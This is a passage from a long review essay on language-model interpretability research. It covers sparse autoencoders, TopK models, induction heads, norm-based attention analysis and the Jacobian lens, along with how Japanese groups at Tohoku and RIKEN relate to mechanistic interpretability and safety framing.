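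The researchers took this as evidence that bilingual features are crucial to the model's performance. But the comparison may give the mixed features an advantage, because they can be active on both English and Japanese text, whereas single-language features are mostly inactive on text in the other language. Selecting 5,000 features of each type doesn't guarantee adding the same amount of information, and at the strength used here, adding more features always helped more. The mask also selects features by language, not meaning, so it may include features for things like numbers and punctuation. A fairer test would add vectors of equal length.

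Inaba and colleagues acknowledged that the method can't improve a model in practice, because it needs the finished model's hidden states. They suggested that developers could design the later part of training to encourage bilingual knowledge. Testing this would require a new training run.

### Building sparsity into the model

Using a separate autoencoder for each checkpoint makes it hard to follow a single feature through training. Feature 9 at one checkpoint has no connection with feature 9 at the next, so the bilingual study compares proportions rather than individual features. If an autoencoder has no feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, it is also unclear whether the autoencoder missed the concept or the model lacks it.

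Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025), in *TopK Language Models*, tried to avoid both problems by applying the TopK rule inside the language model. In all but the last two layers, the model keeps only the $k$ largest entries of the hidden state:

$$y_i = \begin{cases} g(x_i) & \text{if } x_i \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest entries} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $g$ is a simple nonlinear function. With $k = 64$ and 2,048 entries in the hidden state, about 3 percent of the entries are active at a time. Takahashi and colleagues call each entry a neuron. Training starts with all entries active and phases in the rule over the first 20 percent of the steps, because this greatly improved training.

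They trained ordinary and TopK models with up to 24 layers on about 20 billion tokens. The table shows the results for the 24-layer models, and its last three columns give accuracy in percent. In LAMBADA, the model predicts the last word of a passage. The other two tests are multiple choice, and guessing gives about 25 percent accuracy.

| Model and width | Perplexity | LAMBADA | ARC-Easy | HellaSwag |
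|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 1,024 | 11.76 | 31.6 | 56.3 | 32.1 |
| TopK, 1,024 | 14.96 | 33.3 | 30.5 | 26.0 |
| Ordinary, 2,048 | 9.33 | 38.8 | 64.1 | 37.5 |
| TopK, 2,048 | 11.63 | 35.1 | 32.6 | 27.9 |

Among the wider models, accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, fell by 31 points to little better than guessing. Takahashi and colleagues were therefore wrong to write that the accuracies of these models differ by "just a few points". On three other tests, even the ordinary models score close to chance, so the TopK models could not score much lower.

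*TopK Language Models* (Takahashi [高橋], Inaba [稲葉] and colleagues, 2026), a Japanese follow-up paper without peer review, compared a TopK model of width 3,072 with an ordinary one of width 1,024. Average accuracy was 36.4 percent for the TopK model and 37.7 percent for the ordinary one, and the gap on ARC-Easy was still 10 points. The paper gives perplexities of 2.25 and 2.47, respectively, which must be logarithms, because $e^{2.465}$ is the 11.76 reported in 2025. The TopK model's actual perplexity is therefore about 9.45, slightly worse than that of an ordinary model two-thirds as wide. By this measure, a TopK model must be considerably wider to match an ordinary one, though the 2025 design limits the extra parameters by not widening the feed-forward networks.

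### One neuron for "work"

TopK neurons respond to a narrower range of tokens than ordinary ones. Average token entropy was 6 to 7 in the TopK layers, compared with roughly 8 to 9.5 in most layers of the ordinary model. It rose sharply in the last two layers, which don't use TopK.

A second measure, semantic entropy, fell from about 4.3 to between 3.0 and 3.7, but this is harder to interpret. Despite the name, it differs from the measure in the bilingual study. It is the entropy of the similarities between all pairs of tokens that activate a neuron, so it is low whenever those similarities are about equal, whether the tokens are synonyms or all equally unrelated.

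To steer the model, the researchers labeled neurons by hand and added a constant, typically between 5 and 30, to one neuron at every position. They had the model continue "Once upon a time". Without steering, it wrote about two brothers. With the "science" neuron, it wrote about scientists trying to understand how the world was changing. With the "number" neuron, it produced almost only number words. With the "work" neuron, it wrote about a power plant and an engine "driven by a huge engine", which is only loosely related to work and barely grammatical. These examples show that steering one neuron can change the topic, but the paper doesn't report how often this happens or how much steering harms the text in general.

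During the first 1,000 training steps, neuron 894 responded selectively to the token "work" only in the lower layers. Later it did so in nearly all layers.

### What each design guarantees

| | Sparse autoencoder | TopK language model |
|---|---|---|
| Works on an existing model | Yes | No, someone has to train a new one |
| Represents the hidden state exactly | No | Yes |
| Few active features | Yes | Yes, except in the last two layers |
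| Features keep their number between checkpoints | No | Yes, within one training run |
| Each feature has one meaning | No | No |

The main advantage of TopK models is that their neurons are part of the computation, while an autoencoder's feature may describe a pattern the model doesn't use. But the lack of a neuron for a concept doesn't prove that the model lacks the concept. The model can represent the Golden Gate Bridge through a combination of its 64 active neurons, just as an ordinary model can. Takahashi and colleagues compared their neurons with those of an ordinary model, not with an autoencoder's features, so their claim of comparable interpretability remains largely untested.

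### Features that vary between runs

An autoencoder's features depend partly on chance. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting values. Autoencoders with 131,000 features, trained on a feed-forward network in Llama 3 8B, shared only 30 percent of them. TopK autoencoders, which the bilingual study uses, varied more than the older type. Paulo and Belrose concluded that the features are a useful way to divide up the hidden states but not a list of what the model "truly" uses.

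Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) partly answer this in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. The features that reappear in other runs carry most of the information needed to rebuild the hidden states and preserve the model's predictions. The unstable features matter little individually and mostly respond to rare surface forms, but together they often cover the same few dimensions in each run. For example, one autoencoder may describe a plane with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another may describe the same plane with (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71).

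This helps the bilingual study, which relies on proportions rather than particular features, but it is less reassuring for anyone who wants to attach a meaning to a single feature. TopK models avoid the problem only within one training run, since a model trained from different starting values would probably use neuron 894 for something else.

### Missed concepts and partly random autoencoders

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether autoencoders recover features that are known in advance. They built artificial hidden states with 100 entries each, combining about 20 of 3,200 known directions at a time. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real models, four types of autoencoder each explained 71 percent of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the directions, almost all of them common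 ones, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43 percent. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct hidden states well and still miss most of the concepts, especially rare ones.

They also trained autoencoders on real models while keeping some of the autoencoders' weights at or near their random starting values. These scored nearly as well as fully trained ones: 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for targeted edits. This is a serious problem for these benchmarks, but the autoencoders were far from purely random. In one version, each feature direction had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting value, which still allows a learned component up to 0.6 times as long as the whole vector. In the other versions, either the encoder or the decoder could learn freely.

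This criticism only partly applies to the bilingual study, which used the same type of autoencoder at every checkpoint and found mostly incoherent features early in training and coherent ones later. The method alone can't produce that difference, so something in the model must have changed, even if the individual features are artifacts of the autoencoder.

### Simple probes often do better

Simpler methods have often outperformed sparse autoencoders on practical tasks, and *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) lists several examples. Probes on autoencoder features did worse than plain logistic regression on the hidden states, even with little data, wrong labels or test data that differed from the training data. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) is the main study of this comparison. Autoencoder features were also worse for steering than either prompting the model or using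 a direction computed as the difference between two average hidden states. Google DeepMind reported similarly disappointing results on a safety-relevant probing task.

These comparisons are fair when researchers already know what they are looking for. To detect a birth year or a false answer, they can collect labeled examples and train a probe, as Inui's team usually does. The comparisons are less informative about the search for concepts that nobody thought to label, which was the original purpose of autoencoders. Inaba and colleagues could not have labeled 32,768 features in advance at every checkpoint. But a probe trained on English and tested on Japanese would probably be more reliable than an autoencoder for confirming that a particular concept becomes bilingual late in training.

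## How the Japanese work relates to mechanistic interpretability elsewhere

Several ideas in the later Japanese studies, including induction heads and superposition, come from mechanistic interpretability, a field that grew out of work at OpenAI and Anthropic. The field's first major paper on Transformers appeared in December 2021, about a year after the full version of the norm paper, and divides an attention head's output in almost the same way.

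### Reverse engineering a small Transformer

Chris Olah coined the name "mechanistic interpretability" at OpenAI, in a series of articles about image-recognition networks that began in March 2020. At the time, most researchers interpreted such networks with saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most influence the output. According to *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), Olah wanted a name that distinguished his work from those maps. The articles describe a network as features joined into circuits. A feature is something the network detects, such as a curve, and a circuit is a group of connected components that carries out a recognizable computation.

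Olah and some of his colleagues then moved to Anthropic and turned to language models. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) defined the field's aim as reverse engineering a model's computations, much as a programmer might reconstruct readable source code from a compiled program. They hoped this would help explain and predict harmful behavior.

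They started with models of at most two layers and no feed-forward networks. They also ignored layer normalization and constants. What remains of a one-layer model is a sum of separate paths from the input tokens to the scores for the next token:

$$\mathrm{scores}_i = \boldsymbol{e}_i\boldsymbol{U} + \sum_h\sum_j \alpha^h_{i,j}\,\boldsymbol{e}_j\,\boldsymbol{W}^{V,h}\boldsymbol{W}^{O,h}\,\boldsymbol{U}$$

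Here $\boldsymbol{e}_i$ is the vector of the current token, and $\boldsymbol{U}$ turns a vector into one score per vocabulary entry. The first term depends only on the current token and can encode, for example, that "Obama" often follows "Barack". Each of the other terms is the effect of one head attending to one token.

Elhage and colleagues could explain some odd predictions from the parameters alone. One head made "mind" more likely after "keep … in" and "bay" more likely after "keep … at". A head computes where to attend separately from what it outputs for the token it attends to. When this head attends to "keep", it promotes both "mind" and "bay", so it also makes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely.

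In two-layer models, Elhage and colleagues found induction heads and worked out how they operate. A head in the first layer copies information about each token to the position after it. If a text contains "Mrs Potter" and later "Mrs" again, this head marks "Potter" as a token that follows "Mrs". At the second "Mrs", the induction head attends to the token with that mark and raises the probability of "Potter" as the next word. The heads did the same with random tokens repeated three times, where ordinary word statistics don't help. This is strong evidence for the explanation in these small models. Elhage and colleagues acknowledged their lack of progress on feed-forward networks as a major weakness.

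### What the field studies now

Complete reverse engineering is now one goal among several. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes six research orientations. One aims for a complete account of the mechanism, and another for interventions that do well on practical safety tasks. The others study how models learn, trace the causes of their behavior, have models interpret themselves, or automate the research.

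*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, is an example of how the field has changed. Its main method, the Jacobian lens, estimates which words a hidden state makes the model more likely to produce, either immediately or later in the text. An older method, the logit lens, compares a hidden state from a middle layer with the vocabulary as if it came from the last layer. The Jacobian lens first translates it with a matrix:

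$$\boldsymbol{J}_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial \boldsymbol{h}_{\mathrm{final},t'}}{\partial \boldsymbol{h}_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \mathrm{lens}(\boldsymbol{h}_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\boldsymbol{W}_U\,\mathrm{norm}(\boldsymbol{J}_\ell\boldsymbol{h}_\ell)\right)$$

All vectors are columns. The derivative measures how a small change to the hidden state at position $t$ in layer $\ell$ affects the last layer at the same or a later position $t'$. The researchers averaged it over positions and 1,000 prompts, so the matrix reflects a hidden state's general effect rather than its effect in one context. Multiplying by $\boldsymbol{W}_U$ then gives a score for each vocabulary entry.

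When researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", although neither word is in the prompt or the answer. The researchers use the term "J-space" for the part of the hidden states that the lens can describe. When they suppressed it, the model still wrote fluently but had difficulty with more complex reasoning.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares the J-space with the "global workspace", a neuroscience theory about information that many processes in the brain can use. It gives the example of a deliberate plan to go shopping, which people can describe, unlike the constant adjustments to their posture.

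The lens picks out directions by their effect on words, so it always returns words. A list that fits the task therefore doesn't show that the model reasons with those concepts. The suppression experiments are better evidence of that. The lens also covers only concepts that have a single token, and its results are mostly uninterpretable in about the first third of the layers.

Research on the Jacobian lens is close to the hidden-state studies by Inui's team at RIKEN. The main difference is that Heinzerling and Inui needed a list of birth years to find a birth-year direction, whereas the Jacobian lens needs no labels because it has one direction for every vocabulary entry.

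### Moving and adding

In an appendix to the 2024 version of their feed-forward study, Kobayashi and colleagues discussed their relationship to mechanistic interpretability. They wrote that NLP researchers had learned a great deal about neural networks under names such as explainability and probing, while researchers at companies such as Google, Anthropic and OpenAI had interpreted models' internal parameters under the name of mechanistic interpretability. They added that the two lines of research shared much technical ground but exchanged less than they could.

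They compared their own analysis to two instructions in assembly language, a readable form of machine code. MOV copies a value from one place to another, and ADD adds one value to another. Similarly, a layer moves some of one token's content to another token's vector and adds it there, and an attention map records how much.

The comparison between an attention head and a MOV instruction fits, and Elhage and colleagues also describe moving information as the head's basic function. But unlike a MOV instruction, which specifies the value it copies, an attention map gives only the size of a contribution.

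### Induction heads and the norm measure

Kobayashi and colleagues gave the discovery of induction heads as an example of exchange between the two fields, writing that Elhage and colleagues had discovered them by looking at norm-based attention maps. The 2021 paper by Elhage and colleagues supports only part of this account.

Elhage and colleagues displayed induction heads with a very similar measure. In their diagrams, they multiplied each attention weight by the length of the token's value vector, and noted that "Kobayashi et al." had also recently introduced this approach. They included vector length because induction heads that have no match attend to the first token, whose value vector is short, just as BERT attends to separators with short vectors.

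The two measures differ in one step:

$$\alpha_{i,j}\,\|\boldsymbol{v}(\boldsymbol{x}_j)\| \qquad \text{and} \qquad \alpha_{i,j}\,\|\boldsymbol{v}(\boldsymbol{x}_j)\,\boldsymbol{W}^O\|$$

Anthropic's measure leaves out the output matrix. Suppose two tokens each have an attention weight of 0.5, their value vectors are (3, 0) and (0, 3), and the output matrix doubles the first entry and divides the second by ten. Anthropic's measure gives both tokens 1.5. The norm-based measure gives 3 and 0.15, which are the lengths of the vectors the head adds.

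The paper doesn't support the claim about the discovery. It credits Olah with finding induction heads but doesn't describe how he first noticed them. For the two-layer model, Elhage and colleagues explained that they had first looked at these heads because of a score computed from the parameters:

$$\frac{\|\boldsymbol{W}_{QK}\,\boldsymbol{W}_{OV}\|_F}{\|\boldsymbol{W}_{QK}\|_F\,\|\boldsymbol{W}_{OV}\|_F}$$

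$\boldsymbol{W}_{OV}$ is the product of the output and value matrices of a first-layer head, $\boldsymbol{W}_{QK}$ combines the query and key matrices of a second-layer head, and $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. A high score means that the second head's attention depends heavily on the first head's output. Computing the score doesn't require a text or an attention map.

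A software bug had distorted the score, making it respond very strongly to induction heads and filter out other connections between heads. The corrected figures still show the connection to the previous-token head, but two of the induction heads also use another first-layer head, which attends to the last several tokens. Norm-weighted maps helped to show what the heads do, but the published account of how Anthropic identified them starts with the parameters.

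### The same matrix product

The two lines of research overlap most clearly in their mathematics. The vector that Kobayashi and colleagues measure is

$$\alpha_{i,j}\,f(\boldsymbol{x}_j) = \alpha_{i,j}\left(\boldsymbol{x}_j\boldsymbol{W}^V\boldsymbol{W}^O + \boldsymbol{b}^V\boldsymbol{W}^O\right)$$

Elhage and colleagues write vectors as columns, so their matrices are in the opposite order:

$$\boldsymbol{h}(\boldsymbol{x})_i = \sum_j A_{i,j}\,\boldsymbol{W}_O\boldsymbol{W}_V\,\boldsymbol{x}_j$$

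Apart from the constant $\boldsymbol{b}^V\boldsymbol{W}^O$, each term in this sum is the same vector. The constant has no effect on how the head's output depends on attention, because the weights add up to 1:

$$\sum_j \alpha_{i,j}\,\boldsymbol{b}^V\boldsymbol{W}^O = \boldsymbol{b}^V\boldsymbol{W}^O$$

The head adds this same vector whichever tokens it attends to. The 2020 version of the norm measure includes the vector in every token's contribution, but the 2024 version leaves it out, which makes the contributions identical to Anthropic's.

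The two groups also handled the nonlinear steps similarly. Elhage and colleagues suggested running a model once, recording its attention weights, and holding them fixed in a second run. In an attention-only model without normalization, the output is then a linear function of the input tokens. They noted that layer normalization only adds a division by a single number, which they treated as a variable scaling factor. Kobayashi and colleagues also take the weights and the divisor from each run, so each group's decomposition is exact only for the run it came from.

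Kobayashi and colleagues used the vector's length to measure how much one token contributes to another in a particular text, whereas Elhage and colleagues multiplied the matrices by the vocabulary vectors on both sides. In their one-layer models, this gives each head a table of about 50,000 by 50,000 entries that shows how attending to any token changes the score of any possible next token. They estimated from these tables that 10 of the 12 heads in one model mainly copied, meaning that attending to a token made the same token more likely to come next. They cautioned that their test for copying, based on the table's eigenvalues, was strong evidence but not proof.

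The norm shows that a head moved a long vector from "keep" in this sentence, and the table shows that this vector promotes "mind" and "bay". The table applies to any text but doesn't show which of its 2.5 billion entries matter in practice.

Later work from Tohoku is even closer to Anthropic's. To study detokenization, Kamoda and colleagues used the product of the query and key matrices to find which tokens attend to each other, as Elhage and colleagues had done with small models. Elhage and colleagues had also noticed neurons whose input and output weights point in nearly opposite directions, and suggested these neurons delete information that is no longer needed. Gerstner and Schütze later defined such neurons as a separate class and counted them in 12 models.

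### Different goals and different models

Elhage and colleagues thought their work differed from earlier studies of attention heads mainly in its goal, which was to explain the whole mechanism from input to output. Earlier researchers had mostly described attention patterns. Most of the Tohoku studies address narrower questions, many of them about language, such as how a model joins pieces of words, treats common words or connects "who" with its verb.

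| | Norm-based analysis, 2020–2024 | Transformer circuits, 2021 | Jacobian lens, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main question | How much does each token contribute to another token's vector? | Which algorithm do the heads carry out together? | Which words does a hidden state make more likely? |
| Main models | BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and OPT | Anthropic's own models with up to two layers | Claude models, including Sonnet 4.5 |
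| Main omission | Why a head attends where it does | Feed-forward networks | Concepts without a token of their own |

The omission in norm-based analysis matters when heads work together. In the "Mrs Potter" example, a map of the first head shows only that it attends to the previous token. To understand the first head's purpose, one must know that the induction head uses its output to decide where to attend. Elhage and colleagues answered part of the 2019 dispute that norms leave open. They argued that a head's attention pattern can be read fairly directly when the head acts alone, but can mislead when later heads build on its output.

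The Japanese researchers studied parts of the transformer that Anthropic had left out for simplicity. Elhage and colleagues omitted constants and layer normalization and considered this a superficial change, because one can usually merge them into neighboring matrices. The merging is legitimate, but these parts can still affect a model's behavior. Kamoda and colleagues found that constants in GPT-2's queries favor recent tokens, and Kobayashi and colleagues found that a constant in its last layer normalization favors common words. Elhage and colleagues had expected constants in attention-only models to act mostly as fixed additions to word scores, and the constant in GPT-2's last normalization also works this way.

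Kobayashi and colleagues hoped that their method could help mechanistic interpretability research on feed-forward networks. The method tracks each token's contribution through these networks, but only for one text at a time. Elhage and colleagues wanted to know what the neurons represent and how the model uses them, which an attention map can't show.

Anthropic's early work didn't depend on large models. Each layer of its two-layer models typically had 12 heads of 64 dimensions, the same as a layer of BERT-base. Anthropic's advantage was that it could train models for its research and had staff to build the software. By 2026, it was studying Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose parameters aren't public, so outside researchers can't repeat those experiments on the same model. They can still apply the Jacobian lens to open models, and results for some of these are online. The Japanese studies of BERT,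 GPT-2 and Llama are easier to check because anyone can download the models.

### What counts as "mechanistic"

Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe argued in 2024 that the word "mechanistic" had become ambiguous, and distinguished four uses of it. (Wiegreffe had also co-written the 2019 reply defending attention as explanation.) The last two columns of the table apply these four uses to two examples of the Japanese work.

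| Use of the term | What it covers | Norm-based analysis of 2020 | Kumon and Yanaka's patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow technical | Research that finds causal mechanisms inside the model | Doubtful, because it has no interventions | Yes |
| Broad technical | Any description of a model's internals | Yes | Yes |
| Narrow cultural | Work from the mechanistic interpretability community | No | Probably not |
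| Broad cultural | Any interpretability research | Yes | Yes |

The first row depends on how strictly one defines a causal mechanism. Some researchers require a complete causal path from the input to the output. Saphra and Wiegreffe pointed out that induction heads, the field's best-known finding, would fail this test because they are only one part of such a path.

Saphra and Wiegreffe attributed the confusion to a historical accident. NLP researchers had held a large annual workshop on interpretability, BlackboxNLP, since 2018, and ACL had given the subject its own conference track in 2020. Mechanistic interpretability began in computer vision, where its approach was new. When its researchers moved to language models in 2021, many didn't engage with the people already studying them. Saphra and Wiegreffe argued that mechanistic interpretability researchers have since often reinvented older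 methods and repeated older debates.

They listed the 2020 norm paper among the long-standing solutions to known problems with attention weights. They also observed that popular guides to mechanistic interpretability often start with papers from 2021 or 2022, so a newcomer who relies on one could easily miss the 2020 paper.

This criticism applies more fairly to the guides than to the field's founding paper on Transformers. In that paper, Elhage and colleagues credited Kobayashi's method, discussed the dispute over attention weights, and said that most of their mathematical observations weren't new. Saphra and Wiegreffe also acknowledged that the work on induction heads went beyond earlier studies, which had mostly described individual heads rather than how they interact.

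The communities have since grown closer. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) brought together researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities. Saphra is also a co-author of the 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues, who write that scattered communities increasingly came together under the name "mechanistic interpretability". They define the field as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behavior, and count much earlier work as part of its history.

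This definition makes a researcher's community less important, but it doesn't settle what evidence a mechanistic claim needs. For the norm-based studies, that question matters more than whether they are called mechanistic. Barez and colleagues list probing next to mechanistic methods in one chapter and discuss it among the field's tools in another.

### The name reaches Japan

By 2024, Kobayashi and colleagues had begun to use the vocabulary of mechanistic interpretability. In the introduction to their paper that year, they cited their 2020 and 2021 studies as contributions to the "mechanistic interpretation" of Transformers.

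In July 2026, the Tohoku NLP Group announced that a survey by Aoki, Takatsuki, Minegishi and Cho, whose title translates as "Mechanistic Interpretability: A New Current in Interpretability Research", had won the Best Paper Award for the 40th anniversary of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence. Cho and Minegishi are the two with ties to RIKEN AIP. The first author, 青木洸士郎, is at Waseda University and the National Institute of Informatics, and is not the Aoki who studied distractors in mathematics problems at Tohoku. The prize therefore shows that the subject has gained recognition in Japanese AI research generally, not just in the Tohoku group.

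Aoki presented a study at the society's conference in June that groups the loss curves of language models to interpret how the models learn. One co-author, 磯沼大, also has a post at Tohoku. The study fits with mechanistic interpretability work that tracks models through training, as Inaba and colleagues did with sparse autoencoders.

Ryosuke Takahashi, a Tohoku doctoral student who led the studies of deleted facts and TopK language models, now lists "Mechanistic Interpretability of LMs" first among his research interests. Since August 2025, he has been in a joint doctoral program between Tohoku and MBZUAI, where Inui has his main post.

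The name "mechanistic interpretability" alone is weak evidence of a change in research, since Saphra and Wiegreffe observed that funding and social incentives encourage NLP researchers to adopt it. The methods are better evidence. Since 2024, Tohoku and RIKEN researchers have patched attention heads, removed induction heads and trained sparse autoencoders, all standard techniques in mechanistic interpretability. There are fewer signs that the Japanese work has influenced research elsewhere since Anthropic used the norm measure in 2021. Neither the 2025 overview of open problems nor the 2026 survey has an author who lists a Japanese institution.

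## Whether the motive has moved toward AI safety since 2023

Kobayashi and colleagues began studying attention in 2020 to understand Transformers and help improve them. Since 2025, Inui's team at RIKEN has described research on model internals as necessary for safety. But the wording has changed more than the motives for individual studies, and in the statements discussed here, the Tohoku and RIKEN researchers don't name misaligned or uncontrolled AI as the danger.

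"Safety" can mean very different things. One researcher may worry that a model rates women's job applications lower than men's, and another that a model will deceive the people who test it. Four categories, from weakest to strongest, keep these concerns apart:

- No safety aim: the researchers want to understand models, improve them or use them for something else.
- Bias or trust: they want systems to be fair, reliable, transparent or able to explain themselves.
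- Safety in general: they mention safety or alignment without describing a danger.
- Misalignment: they describe systems that pursue goals nobody intended or that people can't control.

The strongest aim in a document decides its category.

### Stated aims from 2020 to 2026

In the 2020 paper, Kobayashi and colleagues hoped their findings would help researchers interpret language systems and develop a "more sophisticated" Transformer. That paper has no ethics statement. In the ethics statement of the 2024 version of their feed-forward study, they mention that neural networks make biased predictions, for example about gender, and say their method may help researchers understand such behavior in the future.

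The ethics statement is weak evidence of why the researchers did the study. ICLR encourages authors to add one, so these researchers may have looked for a social benefit only when they submitted the paper. In the introduction, they give technical reasons, such as the large share of parameters in feed-forward networks and the lack of earlier analysis. Their main experiments don't measure bias.

RIKEN AIP's teams present posters at a symposium every March, so the posters can be used to date the change in wording. On its 2024 poster, RIKEN's Natural Language Understanding Team said its goal was an AI that assesses students' answers and explanations and gives immediate feedback. The team expected teachers to spend less time on marking and companies to save on scoring. The poster's publication list already included two of Kobayashi's papers on Transformers, so the team was studying model internals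 while presenting education as its purpose. A symposium document from RIKEN AIP (2022), probably by the same team, is also partly about education and shows a tool that corrects learners' English and explains the corrections.

Between March 2024 and March 2025, RIKEN's team replaced education with generative AI as its starting point. The team wrote on its March 2025 poster that "Mechanistic understanding of GenAI is needed to ensure safety, fairness, and trustworthiness," and repeated the sentence on its March 2026 poster.

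The poster format doesn't explain why the team chose a different benefit in 2026, since it had to name a benefit on both posters. The 2024 poster had a heading for expected effects, and the 2026 poster has one for "Vision and Social Impact".

Elsewhere, the same researchers describe their goals in terms of trust. On RIKEN AIP's *Kentaro Inui* page, the team says it aims for systems that are "powerful, transparent, reliable, and grounded in scientific understanding". It wants to build new kinds of models with "mechanistic guarantees" and with explanations suited to different users, from the general public to engineers. Guarantees about a model's internals could help with safety, but the team connects them with understanding and usability. It also still works with companies in educational AI.

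The Sakaguchi-Inui Laboratory at Tohoku University has changed its description too. Its 2024 page doesn't list the analysis of neural networks among its themes, but its newer website lists mechanistic interpretability as one of six research topics, with the aim of "more reliable and transparent AI systems". Yanaka's team at RIKEN similarly writes that "truly reliable AI" requires progress on explainability.

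Tohoku's Center for Language AI Research comes closest to the concerns of AI safety researchers. It plans to strengthen "AI alignment/safety research" (alignment usually means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) and mentions balancing the development and control of AI. But the center doesn't describe what could go wrong, so its statement belongs under safety in general. It also lists alignment research separately from its plan to explain the principles of generative AI, whereas Inui's team presents understanding as a means to safety.

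| Date | Document | Stated aim | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | First norm paper | Understand and improve Transformers | No safety aim |
| 2024 | Feed-forward paper at ICLR | Possible help with biased behavior | Bias or trust |
| March 2024 | Poster of Inui's RIKEN team | AI that assesses students | No safety aim |
| March 2025 | Poster of Inui's RIKEN team | Safety, fairness and trustworthiness | Safety in general |
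| March 2026 | Poster of Inui's RIKEN team | Safety, fairness and trustworthiness | Safety in general |
| 2026 | Sakaguchi-Inui Laboratory website | Reliable and transparent systems | Bias or trust |
| Undated | RIKEN AIP's page on Inui | Powerful, transparent and reliable systems | Bias or trust |
| Undated | RIKEN page on Yanaka's team | Truly reliable AI | Bias or trust |
| Undated | Center for Language AI Research | Alignment and safety research, among other aims | Safety in general |

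These documents are not independent. Inui leads the RIKEN team, shares the laboratory and holds a post at the university, so a change in how he describes his work could affect most of the table. The sample is also small, with only two research papers, both by the same four authors.

### The studies behind the mission statement

The 2026 poster also gives short motivations for seven studies, none of which mentions safety. The team studied sycophancy because it "harms factual reliability", and false beliefs because models often reason incorrectly. It studied the recall of earlier text because models are unreliable as stores of knowledge. The bilingual study is about how language ability develops, and the entity study is about whether models can tell entities apart. Another tests whether models can handle the Japanese calendar, and traces their mistakes partly to a bias toward the Gregorian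 one. The team calls repetition "harmful" in its summary of the repetition neuron study, but this refers to poor text.

Several of these problems could matter for safety. A model that abandons a correct answer under mild pressure might also endorse a dangerous plan, and many safety researchers study sycophancy for this reason. But the team's stated concern is that users get wrong answers, so the experiments on sycophancy and false beliefs fit better under trust than under safety.

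The new mission statement also covers research that began under the old one. The two studies at the top of the 2025 poster, on birth years and on objects in boxes, came out in 2024. The team may have recognized a safety benefit in work it had started for other reasons. That would be a change in how it understands the work, but it wouldn't show that safety motivated the experiments.

### What the paper titles show

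If concern about safety had changed the choice of projects, the change would probably appear in the publications. The table below covers the ACL and EMNLP papers, including Findings, listed in the Tohoku NLP Group's *Archives* (2025) and *News* (2026). It excludes workshop papers and system demonstrations.

The counts use titles alone. A paper counts as work on internals if its title names a component, an internal representation or a mechanism inside a model. It counts as work on bias or trust, or as work on safety, only if its title names that concern.

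| Conference | Papers | Internals | Bias or trust | Safety or misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACL 2025 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| EMNLP 2025 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| ACL 2026 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| EMNLP 2026 | 11 | 6 | 2 | 0 |

The six EMNLP 2026 papers on internals are about probe robustness, diagrams in vision-language models, attention sinks, weakening neurons, Arabic dialects, and memory in Mamba, an alternative to the Transformer. The paper on probes also counts under bias or trust, because its title describes estimates of uncertainty as "reliable". The other paper in that column is a benchmark of cultural biases in Asian languages. Two of its 20 authors, Mengyu Ye and Sakaguchi, belong to the Tohoku group.

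Judging by titles, work on model internals rose from 1 of 11 papers in 2025 to 9 of 18 in 2026, but no title in either year mentions safety. Titles are a crude guide, however. Classifying by title misses *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, which is entirely about hidden states, so the 2025 figure is too low. Two titles from 2026 are also hard to classify, one about averaging token vectors and the other about an "interpretable space" for literary style. The table counts neither as work on internals.

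A paper may state a safety motive in its abstract or introduction but not in its title. The zeros therefore show that the group doesn't advertise its papers as safety research in their titles, but some of the researchers may still have had safety in mind. Titles may also follow fashion. If researchers now put "neurons" or "mechanisms" in titles they would once have worded differently, the count for internals would rise without any change in the research.

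### Exclusive unlearning and other possible safety work

Some of the work most relevant to safety is unrelated to interpretability. For example, the Tohoku NLP Group reports that Mutsumi Sasaki, a master's student, gave a talk on "exclusive unlearning" in March 2026.

Exclusive unlearning trains a model to forget everything except what developers choose to keep, whereas ordinary unlearning removes only what they list. Yohei Oseki's 2025 slides on the principles of language models, *大規模言語モデルの原理解明*, illustrate the method with a diagram in which only the selected knowledge and abilities remain.

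Exclusive unlearning could be useful for safety because nobody can list every dangerous thing a model might have learned. If a model has learned about 1,000 harmful topics and its developers think of 900, ordinary unlearning would leave the other 100 untouched even if it worked perfectly. Exclusive unlearning would remove those too, unless they overlap with something on the list of knowledge to keep.

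That exception could be a serious problem. A medical assistant needs information about which doses of a drug are lethal, and the same information could help a poisoner. The method would also remove harmless abilities that the developers forgot to list, so it suits a narrow product better than a general assistant. It is also hard to tell whether the method has erased knowledge from a model or only suppressed it in the output, though probes could help.

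Sasaki's talk may or may not be evidence of a safety motive. On his slides, Oseki lists unlearning next to pre-training and post-training as a way to study how models learn, but doesn't mention a use for it. Companies might also want unlearning for privacy or copyright reasons.

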